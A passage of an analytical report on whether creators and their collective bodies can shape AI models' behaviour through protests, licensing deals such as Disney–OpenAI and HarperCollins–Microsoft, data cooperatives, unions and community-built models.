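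Contributors also have more leverage if they have somewhere else to go. Some Stack Exchange users had been moving since 2019 to Codidact, a non-profit alternative that gives contributors more influence but lacks Stack Exchange's users and accumulated answers. One interviewee who had moved there said, "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Wu and colleagues recommend that communities keep copies of their data and meet regularly outside the platform before a crisis, so that a threat to leave is believable.

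### Contributors who drift away

People may also stop contributing without protesting. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the numbers of people asking questions, answering them and commenting on Stack Overflow all fell after ChatGPT's release. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI reduced activity on the site, particularly among new users. Another study they cite found that the number and quality of answers fell substantially, particularly among heavy users, who may have lost motivation or a sense of belonging. There is early evidence of similar effects on some kinds of Wikipedia article.

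These declines could eventually matter to AI developers, who need people to write about new programming languages and new bugs. But unlike a strike, they can't be ended by negotiation. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow does so because it's more convenient, and she isn't offering to return if OpenAI changes its model. The declines also hurt Stack Overflow first, and may leave it more dependent on income from selling its archive to AI developers.

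The interviews suggest that the contributors who stayed would have accepted fairly modest terms. Several valued credit highly, and one complained that after 15 years of supplying data "we are not even mentioned". Another said people understood why the company wanted to make money from commercial users, but saw closing the archive to researchers as a serious breach. Nearly all of the 14 interviewees had spent at least five years on the network, so their views are better evidence of the wishes of committed volunteers than of occasional users.

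Some Reddit users have discussed training data more directly. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) analysed posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a subreddit about openly available models. Of the 66 mentions it classed under data, 27 were about licensing, the largest topic, and ten were about the value of the work that goes into producing data. One commenter called training on material without permission "looting the commons". Another thought that learning from openly licensed code created no duty to publish one's own. Both were arguing about what developers may take and what they owe in return, not about what a model should value.

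### Their host and the developers

The Stack Exchange strikers and the Wikipedia editors both got their hosts to reverse rules or plans, but none of the three disputes led a developer to revise a model's values. The protesters hardly tried to influence the models, though. Reddit's moderators wanted affordable apps, Wikipedia's editors wanted control of their own pages, and Ben wanted to keep his answers from OpenAI. The disputes therefore can't show how a developer would respond to a determined campaign about its model's rules.

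These protests give some reason to expect that a campaign aimed at AI developers would be harder. When moderators stop work, spam appears on their host's site within hours, but a developer that already has 15 years of answers can go on using them even if nobody writes another. Even the hosts conceded little on the sale of data. Stack Overflow restored the answers that users had edited in protest, and Reddit kept its data contracts.

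Contributors came closest to affecting an outside model when OpenAI promised to credit them in ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's management negotiated that promise, but many contributors had asked for credit. The partnership's use of community feedback could also influence how OpenAI's models answer programming questions, though that is very different from deciding what a model should refuse.

Contributors might therefore do better to seek power over the contracts their host signs. Wu and colleagues propose a review board of users, moderators and staff to examine any data the company shares with AI developers and give permission where necessary. Their main concerns are credit, transparency and licensing terms. A board with real power to refuse could also ask for conditions on how a model behaves. But a developer would have reason to accept them only if it wanted the community's new posts, since it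 could probably get the old ones elsewhere.

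## What conditions besides money do licensing deals contain?

Publishers, record labels and film studios have more bargaining power than Stack Overflow's users because they control large catalogues and many of them can afford to sue. If anyone can make a developer accept rules about how its model behaves, these companies should be able to.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled the fullest list of deals, which covers 24 major ones between 2020 and 2025. Most contracts are secret, so they worked from public announcements, company filings and press reports. They write that 17 of the deals rewarded intermediaries but not the original creators, but their table marks only nine of those 17 as paying creators nothing, and the rest as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. The list also includes satellite images, patient records and the takeover of a software company, so it doesn't reliably show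 how often writers and artists get paid.

The French newspaper Le Monde is an exception, because it gives its journalists 25 per cent of the revenue from its deals with OpenAI and Perplexity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit this to union leverage. But the revenue share gives the journalists no influence over how ChatGPT behaves.

Developers can have legal reasons for keeping contracts secret. Suno, a company whose models generate songs from written prompts, settled a lawsuit with Warner Music in November 2025 and signed a licence. Universal and Sony, which are still suing Suno, asked to see the unredacted contract. As of May 2026 Suno was resisting their request, according to Happy Mag's *A private deal between Warner and Suno is now the most important* (2026). Suno has argued that training is fair use partly because no clear market exists for training licences, and a signed licence is evidence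 that such a market exists.

### Terms that have become public

The table shows the main terms besides money that have become public. The end dates assume that nobody has ended a contract early.

| Kind of term | Known example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Udio, Suno and their label partners promise credit to artists who opt in | In force as of September |
| Limit on quotation | At most 200 consecutive words, or 5 per cent, of a HarperCollins book | Due to last until about late 2027 |
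| Time limit | Three years for HarperCollins, five for News Corp | Due to end in about late 2027 and in 2029 |
| Source of training data | HarperCollins' licensee won't scrape pirate sites | Due to last until about late 2027 |
| Names and voices | Warner's artists choose whether Suno may use theirs | In force as of September, with lawsuits pending |
| Security | Wiley's licensees use its content in a controlled environment | Unclear |
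| Access to tools | News Corp receives credits for OpenAI's software | Due to last until 2029 |
| Distribution | Udio keeps users' songs on its platform, while Suno limits downloads and adds watermarks | In force as of September |
| Consultation | Disney and OpenAI's joint committee | Ended in March |
| Content and purpose | Disney's list of barred uses, and a ban on making new AI-generated books from HarperCollins titles | Disney's ended in March, HarperCollins' is due to last until about late 2027 |

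Several of these terms help the licensor's business without restricting the model. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, receives software credits as part of a deal worth more than $250 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that such credits lock publishers in, because a publisher that builds its systems on a developer's tools finds it hard to leave. News Corp may therefore have less power to demand new conditions in 2029 than it had in 2024.

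A requirement to credit sources can slightly change a model's answers. The German publisher Axel Springer agreed with OpenAI in 2023 that ChatGPT would credit its articles and link to them. This tells users where information came from, but publishers probably ask for it because it sends them readers.

The end of a three-year licence may only stop further training on a book, unless the contract also requires the developer to retire any model already trained on it. A developer can't reliably remove a book from a finished model.

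Suno retired its older models when it released its licensed v6 models on 9 September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports Suno's claim that it trained v6 from scratch on data from Warner, BMG and Believe, and none from Universal or Sony. Universal and Sony sued again within days, arguing that Suno had indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). A label cannot easily check from outside what a model was trained on.

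Suno also trains v6 on its users' preferences. It generates two versions of each song and records which one the user likes better. Users therefore have more influence over the music v6 makes than any published term gives the musicians whose recordings it was trained on.

### HarperCollins' limits on quotation and new books

In November 2024 HarperCollins asked thousands of authors to let it license their nonfiction books to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* describes terms that limit the system's output to 200 consecutive words "and/or" 5 per cent of a book's text. If both limits apply, the system could quote up to 4,000 words of an 80,000-word book, in passages of up to 200 words. The buyer also promised to take action against infringement and not to scrape text from pirate sites. The promise about pirate sites is unusual because it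 helps authors outside the deal.

A deal can also limit what the model is used for. EMARKETER's *Microsoft and HarperCollins sign AI licensing deal, but author opt-in still required* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft won't use the books to make new AI-generated ones. One of the novelists Gero and colleagues interviewed had thought such a ban impossible, but Microsoft apparently agreed to something like it.

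How much the promise restricts the model depends on wording that the companies haven't published. If it only bars Microsoft from producing books itself, the model can behave as before. If it bars anyone from using the model to write a book, Microsoft would have to make the model refuse such requests from every user. The narrower reading seems more likely, since a general-purpose model that wouldn't help with a book would annoy many customers.

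Enforcement probably depends on HarperCollins. Publishers Weekly (2024) reports that authors join through an addendum to their publishing contracts, so their agreement is with the publisher. An author who found the model reproducing a whole chapter might have to persuade HarperCollins to act.

The limits on quotation and on new books both protect the market for books. A doctor who licensed her history of medicine under these terms could object if the model reproduced a chapter, but not if it gave a patient reckless advice.

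### Singers' names and voices

The record labels' deals also give individual artists some control. *Why some musicians aren't happy about labels signing AI deals with platforms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Warner's agreement lets artists opt in to Suno's use of their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in AI-generated music. If it works as described, the agreement restricts what Suno's models can produce, because Suno has to prevent them from imitating a Warner singer's voice unless she has agreed.

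An artist's choice may be narrower than it appears. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, acknowledged that labels' existing contracts "will have some say in what an artist can and can't do". The Los Angeles Times reports that it isn't always clear whether opting out keeps an artist's recordings out of training or only out of features for fans. A singer might be able to stop users from borrowing her voice while the model is still trained on her albums. VICE's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026) reports that Suno and Warner didn't disclose how many songs Warner had supplied or whether artists could opt out.

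Some musicians say the labels never had the right to license this control. Jason Isbell and three other artists have sued Suno for letting users generate songs that evoke particular performers. They argue that they own the rights to their identities regardless of who owns the recordings. Suno disputes their claims. Their argument, like Equity's proposal in Britain, doesn't depend on what a model was trained on.

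Universal favours a "walled garden", and in its deal with Udio, another song generator, users can't download their songs or release them elsewhere. This may protect musicians from competing with large numbers of machine-made songs on streaming services, but it doesn't change which songs the model can write.

### Disney's brand rules

Of the known deals, the one between Disney and OpenAI came closest to giving a licensor a part in governing a model's behaviour. In December 2025 the companies announced a three-year licence that would let users of the video generator Sora make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Axios' *Walt Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for Sora* (2025) reports that a joint committee would watch for videos that broke the rules in a "voluminous brand appendix", which set out uses that Disney didn't want people to associate with its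 characters. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reports that the terms ruled out sex, drugs, alcohol and meetings with other companies' characters.

The arrangement included written rules about output and a seat on the body that monitored it, which is much of what a contributor seeking a say in a model's values might want, but the rules covered only Disney's characters. Sora would have had to refuse a video of a drunken Mickey Mouse, but a user could still have requested one of an invented drunken mouse. The ban on meetings with other companies' characters is even clearer evidence that the rules were meant to protect Disney's characters rather than to shape Sora's values, because hardly anyone thinks it would be immoral for Mickey to meet Bugs Bunny.

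Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive at the time, also described the rules in terms of customers, saying that OpenAI's guardrails left "nothing to be concerned about from a consumer perspective" (Fortune, 2025). These terms protected Disney's brand, though a family entertainment company may well have sincere views about what children should see.

In its announcement, OpenAI made broader commitments, including age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful content. These are closer to a view about what a model should value, and they would have covered videos without Disney characters. But OpenAI presented them as continuing its existing work, so it's hard to tell whether Disney obtained anything new.

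Disney may have got its seat on the committee because it owned famous characters, not because it contributed training data. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* describes the deal as letting OpenAI train Sora to depict the characters, but Jacobs, in *Disney strikes $1 billion deal with OpenAI*, reports that Disney supplied no film library for training. If Jacobs is right, Disney got the seat because of its characters, and a company that had contributed nothing to the training data could have got the same.

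The actors and animators who made those characters famous had a smaller part in the deal. The licence excluded actors' voices and likenesses, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it would monitor the deal, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025). Both companies assured the union that they would meet their obligations to performers. The announcement gave the animators no role.

The deal lasted about three months. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, and OpenAI and Disney began to wind down their partnership (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal*, 2026). They had not yet negotiated the definitive agreements when they announced the deal. The episode is good evidence that a leading developer was willing to accept detailed rules from a licensor, but it doesn't show whether the rules would have worked.

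### Whether creators could refuse

HarperCollins' authors could decline the deal. Alice Robb, who covered it for Bloomberg, received the offer for her own book *Why We Dream*, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*. The Authors Guild understands that the publisher took account of comments from authors and agents when it drafted the addendum, so those authors also had some influence over the terms.

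The Authors Guild wants every publisher to ask in this way. Its *AI Licensing for Authors* argues that AI training isn't a form of publishing, so an ordinary trade contract doesn't let the publisher license it. The Guild thinks authors should usually receive 75 to 85 per cent of the fee, and it objected to HarperCollins' equal split.

The Authors Guild also suggests conditions on output. Under the "training-only" licence described in its *AI Licensing*, the developer must block any use of the work in the model's answers. A licence could also require the developer to stop users from requesting summaries of an author's books, outlines for sequels or imitations of her style. The condition on style could be valuable because a contract can protect style, which copyright law generally doesn't. These conditions all protect an author's own work and income. The Guild's guidance doesn't propose that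 authors restrict military use or ask for any part in writing a model's rules.

Authors who have given up their copyright are in a much weaker position. The Guild concedes that some academic contracts transfer the whole copyright to the publisher, which leaves the author with no legal right to refuse a licence. It considers licensing without the author's permission unethical even then. Some academic presses offer authors only 25 per cent of the licensing fee.

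The people Clementine Collett consulted for her December 2026 report had similar complaints. News Anyway reports that a few publishers are said to be earning millions from AI deals that authors can't opt out of. Some participants said publishers withheld the details as "sensitive commercial information", and that writers found vague or anonymous entries on their royalty statements. Bloomsbury, by contrast, is reportedly asking authors to opt in for a 20 per cent royalty. These accounts are mostly second-hand, but they fit the wider secrecy about contracts. Authors who can't read the licence don't know whether it contains any conditions or whether the developer has broken them.

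Session musicians say nobody asked them either. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the labels had licensed its members' performances to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians or telling the union which recordings were involved. The labels have asked the court to dismiss the case.

*AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same problem with fees in Europe, where licensing pays the rights holder, who may not be the author. The rights holder also gets to set the conditions. A publisher that owns the rights to a pacifist's essays could license them without excluding military customers, and the pacifist might never find out.

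### Who can get such terms

These deals show that developers will accept some rules about output, particularly rules about a work, voice or character that software can recognise. A filter can detect 200 consecutive copied words or Mickey Mouse. A rule against writing propaganda would be much harder to define and check. It would also restrict the model's answers to every customer, including those unrelated to the licensor's work, so a developer would want far more in return, if it agreed at all.

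Disney had unusual bargaining power. Engadget's *Disney's deal with OpenAI is about controlling the future of copyright* argues that Disney could win some control from OpenAI but couldn't have demanded the same from Google, whose parent company was worth more than $3 trillion. Disney had also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to become a major customer, so we can't attribute its influence to the licence alone.

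In November 2026 Disney announced that it would work with the software company Adobe on generative models tailored to its characters and other properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). A studio that commissions its own model can presumably set many of the model's rules without persuading a developer to change a product that millions of other people use.

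Licensing deals are decent evidence that large rights holders can obtain rules about their own property. Individual authors can benefit when their publisher negotiates such rules and asks their permission, as HarperCollins did. No published terms give a licensor of any size a say in a general-purpose model's values, and the licensors don't appear to have asked for one.

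## Would creators' collective bodies bargain over behaviour or only price?

Most authors can't negotiate with an AI developer alone, and the large companies that can negotiate have asked only for rules about their own property. A body representing thousands of creators might have as much bargaining power as a large company but different priorities. It could use that power to influence how a model behaves, or only to get its members more money.

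### Who would make the decisions

Lanier and Weyl called the bodies in their data dignity proposal "mediators of individual data". Each would be a voluntary group with its own rules that bargains for its members and sets standards for the quality of their data. Others have proposed more definite legal forms. The general term for all these bodies is data intermediaries.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) describes data trusts and data cooperatives. In a data trust, people give trustees the rights over their data, and the trustees must use those rights for the members' benefit, under a court's supervision. The founders can require the trustees to consult members regularly or let the trustees decide on their own. In a data cooperative, members have an equal stake and run the organisation together. Cooperatives already existed in 2021, but data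 trusts of this kind still needed testing.

Creators also have older collective bodies. A collecting society such as GEMA licenses the work of many musicians or authors as a package and divides the fees among them. A union negotiates with employers, and its members usually vote on the result.

| Body | Who decides | What it would need in order to bargain over a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator of individual data | Whoever the group's rules appoint, with a duty of loyalty to members | Rules that cover behaviour as well as payment |
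| Data trust | Trustees, supervised by a court | A founding document that names acceptable purposes |
| Data cooperative | Members, with equal stakes | A majority willing to accept a lower price |
| Collecting society | An elected board, sometimes with more votes for high earners | A wider mandate and the right to refuse a licence |
| Union | Elected negotiators, subject to a members' vote | An employer to bargain with, or a law that makes developers negotiate |

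Many proposals go beyond price. Duncan (2023) finds in *Data protection beyond data rights* that some kinds of intermediary would ban certain commercial uses of members' data, while others mainly seek payment. In Stanford HAI's *Radical proposal data cooperatives could give us more power over our data*, Divya Siddarth suggests cooperatives that would limit who may use the data and return the benefits as money, services or recognition.

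Early supporters of data intermediaries advised founders to set them up as cooperatives, so that the owners couldn't take advantage of the members. According to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Data Intermediaries*, few founders took the advice, and some set up private companies instead. An intermediary that earns a commission on sales has a reason to prefer a higher price to a stricter licence.

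### Why information sells badly

The most developed argument for bargaining over AI training comes from Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. It begins with a standard problem in economics and ends with a warning about power:

1. Competition pushes a product's price towards the cost of supplying one more copy. For information, that cost is almost nothing. If two firms hold the same survey, a buyer can play them off against each other until the price is a few pennies, even if the survey cost $100,000 to produce.
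2. Societies have kept information worth producing by limiting competition, through copyright, patents, secrecy and monopolies, or by paying for research with public money. It also helped that extracting useful insights from a mass of published material was slow work.
3. AI makes that work fast and cheap, and it can use the facts and ideas in a book, which copyright doesn't protect.
4. People who produce information therefore earn a smaller share of its value. Some will stop, and others will keep what they know secret.
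5. The gains go to whoever has the most capital to exploit public information. In the extreme case, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity", wealth and information end up with a few actors or even one.

Vincent and colleagues propose an alternative to keeping information private or publishing it for anyone to use. A trusted body would hold the information for a large group of producers and release it on negotiated terms, including "constraints on downstream applications", reporting requirements and future pay. The negotiations would therefore cover more than price. But a constraint on applications restricts use, so it wouldn't by itself give members a say in a model's values.

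To make such talks possible, Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and artists to form joint ventures and close off the ways developers can get the same material without negotiating. Researchers would develop better estimates of what data is worth, so that both sides could tell a good deal from a bad one. Vincent and colleagues think AI companies would benefit too, because people supply better data when they have a stake in the result. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, since AI companies have political influence and national laws are hard to coordinate. They also doubt that open models would solve the problem, because the best models may stay closed and it takes capital to profit from the open ones.

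The early steps of this argument are convincing, but the last is speculative, and Vincent and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. They say little about how a collective body would choose between its members' conflicting demands. They expect trusted representatives to care about members' well-being and culture as well as wealth, but propose no voting rule that would hold the representatives to this.

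### Strikes and antitrust law

To bargain, a collective body needs something it can withhold. In 2019 Vincent and two other researchers simulated data strikes against film recommendation systems and found that a large enough strike could make the recommendations noticeably worse. But those systems need fresh information about people's tastes, while a developer can go on using the novels it already has. A strike is more promising for journalists, who produce new work every day, or for people with unpublished material.

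A bloc of authors also has to stay united, and it loses most of its power if an outsider offers a good substitute, as the Shapley example showed. Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, describe the resulting race to the bottom, in which each holder does better to sell sooner and for less if somebody is going to sell anyway. They report that member-run "data coalitions" have struggled to gain momentum without legal support.

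American antitrust law adds to the difficulty. Independent businesses that agree on a price, or jointly refuse to sell until they get one, can break the law. Employees' unions have an exemption, which covers Hollywood screenwriters because studios usually hire them as employees. The law treats novelists as independent businesses, so the Authors Guild would take a serious legal risk if it organised a strike for higher licence fees. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a "safe harbor", a rule that clearly permits this kind of bargaining, though they admit that collective action can produce unhealthy cartels.

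Courts might treat creators' collective refusal to license their work more leniently if it is over a model's purpose than if it is over pay. In 1982 the US Supreme Court protected a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi by people seeking racial equality. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to defend poor clients until their fees went up. Poets who refused to license their work for weapons would be more like the Mississippi boycotters in their aims. The comparison is imperfect because the poets would be sellers, not customers, and it would be weaker if they also asked for more money.

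### Reasons to expect only price

Nearly every member of a creators' body would like a higher fee, but a pacifist poet and a novelist with a daughter in the army might want opposite rules about military use. The body can also divide a fee among its members, and anyone who dislikes the deal can often withdraw her work. But a rule about a model's behaviour applies to every user, including members who oppose it. Non-members get the same benefit from the rule, so it gives them little reason to join.

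Collecting societies have particularly narrow mandates. Under a long-standing court order, the American music society ASCAP must license public performances to anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. German law similarly requires GEMA to license the rights it manages on reasonable terms. These rules prevent a society with a near-monopoly from abusing its position, but they also prevent it from refusing a licence to a military contractor. When GEMA proposed a licence for AI developers in 2024, its central demand was 30 per cent of their net income from the models.

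### Hollywood's rules on AI

The Writers Guild of America provides the best evidence that a collective body will bargain over AI itself. It struck against the Hollywood studios for nearly five months in 2023. Under the resulting contract, which ran until May 2026, text from an AI model didn't count as literary or source material, so a studio couldn't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio couldn't require writers to use AI, and it had to tell them if material it gave them came from a model. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The guild didn't win a ban on training models with its members' scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that such training was unlawful.

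This shows that a union can make rules about AI a condition of going back to work. But the rules governed studios' behaviour, not a model's values. ChatGPT could still write a screenplay for anyone who asked. The main rules also protected writers' jobs, credit and pay, so we can learn little from them about whether the guild would accept less money in exchange for a more honest chatbot. The writers had power over the studios because production stopped without them, whereas OpenAI could carry on.

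### A dataset owned by choirs

Several experiments have asked creators what a collective body should do. In the most concrete one, 15 British choirs recorded songs by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who trained AI models on the recordings for a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine, a London gallery. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project tried to let the singers govern the dataset afterwards.

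An independent data steward explained the training process to the singers in online meetings, then surveyed them and received at least 100 responses. Only 4 per cent were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with other people training one. Some 92 per cent wanted credit for their choir, and 34 per cent wanted it for themselves. Many disliked hearing their singing called "data".

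The steward also invited the singers to vote on short statements about who might use the recordings and for what. The voting software, Polis, sorted voters into three groups with similar votes. One group was fairly relaxed about sharing, while the other two opposed public release and profit-making uses. But 90 per cent of voters would share the dataset with users who followed its licence, and about 80 per cent favoured non-commercial use with credit, provided users shared their own results on the same terms. Only 37 people voted, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

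The project then turned the preferences into legal documents. A company belonging to the Serpentine would license the recordings, under an agreement with the singers that set out who could use them and for what. Solo singers could also authorise the company to exercise their data protection rights. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card* lists 483 recordings, licensed for machine-learning research and development. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* names participatory decision-making and legal constraints as particular challenges.

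The choirs' experience is decent evidence that a collective body can agree on conditions of use when its members share a project and made the data together. The conditions covered who could use the recordings and on what terms, but not what a model trained on them should refuse to sing.

### Creative Commons and the newsrooms

In October 2023, Creative Commons and the Collective Intelligence Project asked people at the Creative Commons global summit how the organisation should respond to AI training on openly licensed work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* reports that they split into three camps. One wanted Creative Commons to keep to its core mission and promote non-commercial AI, another wanted it to act as a watchdog over AI companies, and the third wanted developers to share the benefits and get authorisation before using traditional knowledge.

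Creative Commons drew up seven principles from the discussion, including public investment in computing and broadly shared prosperity. None of them concerns a general-purpose model's values. One is that the law should go no further than letting creators opt out, because requiring consent would make much of the commons unavailable. Vincent and colleagues, by contrast, want information producers to block any training they haven't negotiated. A body of people who like to share may therefore reject the power to withhold their work, even though that power would help it bargain.

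News organisations are less reluctant to withhold their work. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes a tool that would let them, or a body representing them, control who may train on their private archives. The foundation is building it with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The tool could enforce a refusal, but RadicalxChange presents it as a way to regain bargaining power and doesn't describe any completed deal, so we can't yet tell what news organisations would ask for.

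### Writers who imagined their own model

Guo and colleagues asked writers to imagine a model that they ran themselves. Over 100 people attended four 90-minute online workshops in the first half of 2025. They came up with 259 metaphors for it, including a seed bank, a beehive and the graffiti in a bar's toilets. Small groups then chose a metaphor and worked out who would contribute to the model, look after it and use it, and what each would get.

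The writers insisted on consent, and several groups wanted it to expire unless contributors renewed it. One participant suggested a "kill switch" for a model whose community had drifted away. Most cared little about payment and more about recognition, which might just mean sensing their influence in the model's writing. They wanted small models that could run on their own computers. They disagreed about who should be allowed to contribute. Some worried that unsuitable text would change the model's character, but many disliked excluding people.

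One group of writers compared its model to a monastic order. They liked the idea of a model that reflected a small community's shared code of ethics and didn't claim to be neutral. This is close to a claim to shape the model's values, but these writers had been invited to design a model from the beginning. When researchers asked other writers about commercial models, hardly anyone raised the subject.

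The workshops are weak evidence of what writers in general want. The organisers invited people to discuss what a language model "by creative writers, for creative writers" should be, so those who reject AI altogether had little reason to come. A little over half of the participants had already used language models in their writing, and the organisers had told everyone to think about community control. Participants may also have shown little interest in payment because a small non-commercial model would bring in little money to share.

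### Bargaining with a developer or building a model

Creators who want a say in how models behave could bargain with a large developer or build their own model. Successful bargaining could affect hundreds of millions of users. But it would be slow and expensive, with legal fees and perhaps years of lost licence fees, and the developer could use other people's work instead.

A small model is surprisingly cheap. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six to estimate the calculations needed for pretraining. For a model the size of those in *Alignment Pretraining*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, that gives

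6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

If one chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the training takes about 16,000 chip-hours and costs a little under $50,000. Salaries, failed attempts and post-training would add a good deal to that.

Finding enough text is harder, since 550 billion tokens is about 5.5 million novels. Writers could instead fine-tune an existing model, and on the same assumptions, doing so on 100 novels would take one chip less than 20 minutes. But most existing models learned from text that developers took without consent, which the workshop participants considered unacceptable. A better starting point might be the Common Pile, a collection of out-of-copyright and openly licensed text that the research group EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, along with models trained on it.

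Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2024), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, hope that volunteers could build large models as they built Wikipedia, but list scale, quality control and volunteers' own biases as possible obstacles. At present, a group that builds its own model has nearly complete control over it, but few people use it. The group's rules would not affect how ChatGPT answers a patient who asks about a diagnosis, and Guo and colleagues accept that community models don't solve the problems of commercial ones.

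### Designs that would put behaviour on the table

A creators' body is more likely to raise behaviour if its founding rules tell negotiators to do so. Without that instruction, trustees with a duty to members may feel safer taking the highest offer. The law could also help. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people should be able to form "Data Rights Associations". Technology companies would have to bargain with these associations in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would settle deadlocks. The proposal expressly covers people's interest in deciding what companies use data for.

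American employers must bargain with unions over wages, hours and working conditions, but a union generally can't insist on bargaining over what the company makes. A developer would surely argue that its model's values are a product decision too. Legislators who wanted creators' associations to bargain over those values would have to name them in the law as a compulsory subject.

The voting rule can also determine whether a collective body asks for a behavioural term. Suppose a writers' cooperative has 900 members in three equal groups, each wanting a different rule for a model. Each rule is worth $500 to every member of the group that wants it and nothing to anyone else, and the developer will accept it in return for cutting every member's fee by $150. If members vote on the rules separately, each rule loses by 600 votes to 300, and the cooperative asks only for money. If they vote on all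 three together, every member gives up $450 for a rule worth $500 to them, so the package passes unanimously. This works only if the groups' rules are compatible. No package could satisfy both the pacifist poet and the novelist with a daughter in the army, so they would do better in separate associations.

Separate associations would leave some of the conflict for the developer to resolve. Duncan finds support for data intermediaries across a wide range of political views, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published the proposal for Data Rights Associations, wants technology that strengthens marriage and family life. An association of religious families might demand a model that refuses to write erotica, while an association of fan fiction writers might demand one that agrees to write it. A developer could offer them different versions, but the default could satisfy only one of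 them.

Finally, the association must be able to refuse a deal. It would need material that the developer wants and can't easily get elsewhere, and short licences that force the developer to renegotiate. A group of newsrooms could meet both conditions by supplying fresh reporting, and the choirs met the first by making recordings that nobody else had. An association of novelists would find it much harder, because developers already have so many novels. It might do best to offer something new, such as expert judgements of a model's fiction for use in post-training, in return for helping to write the model's rules for writing stories.
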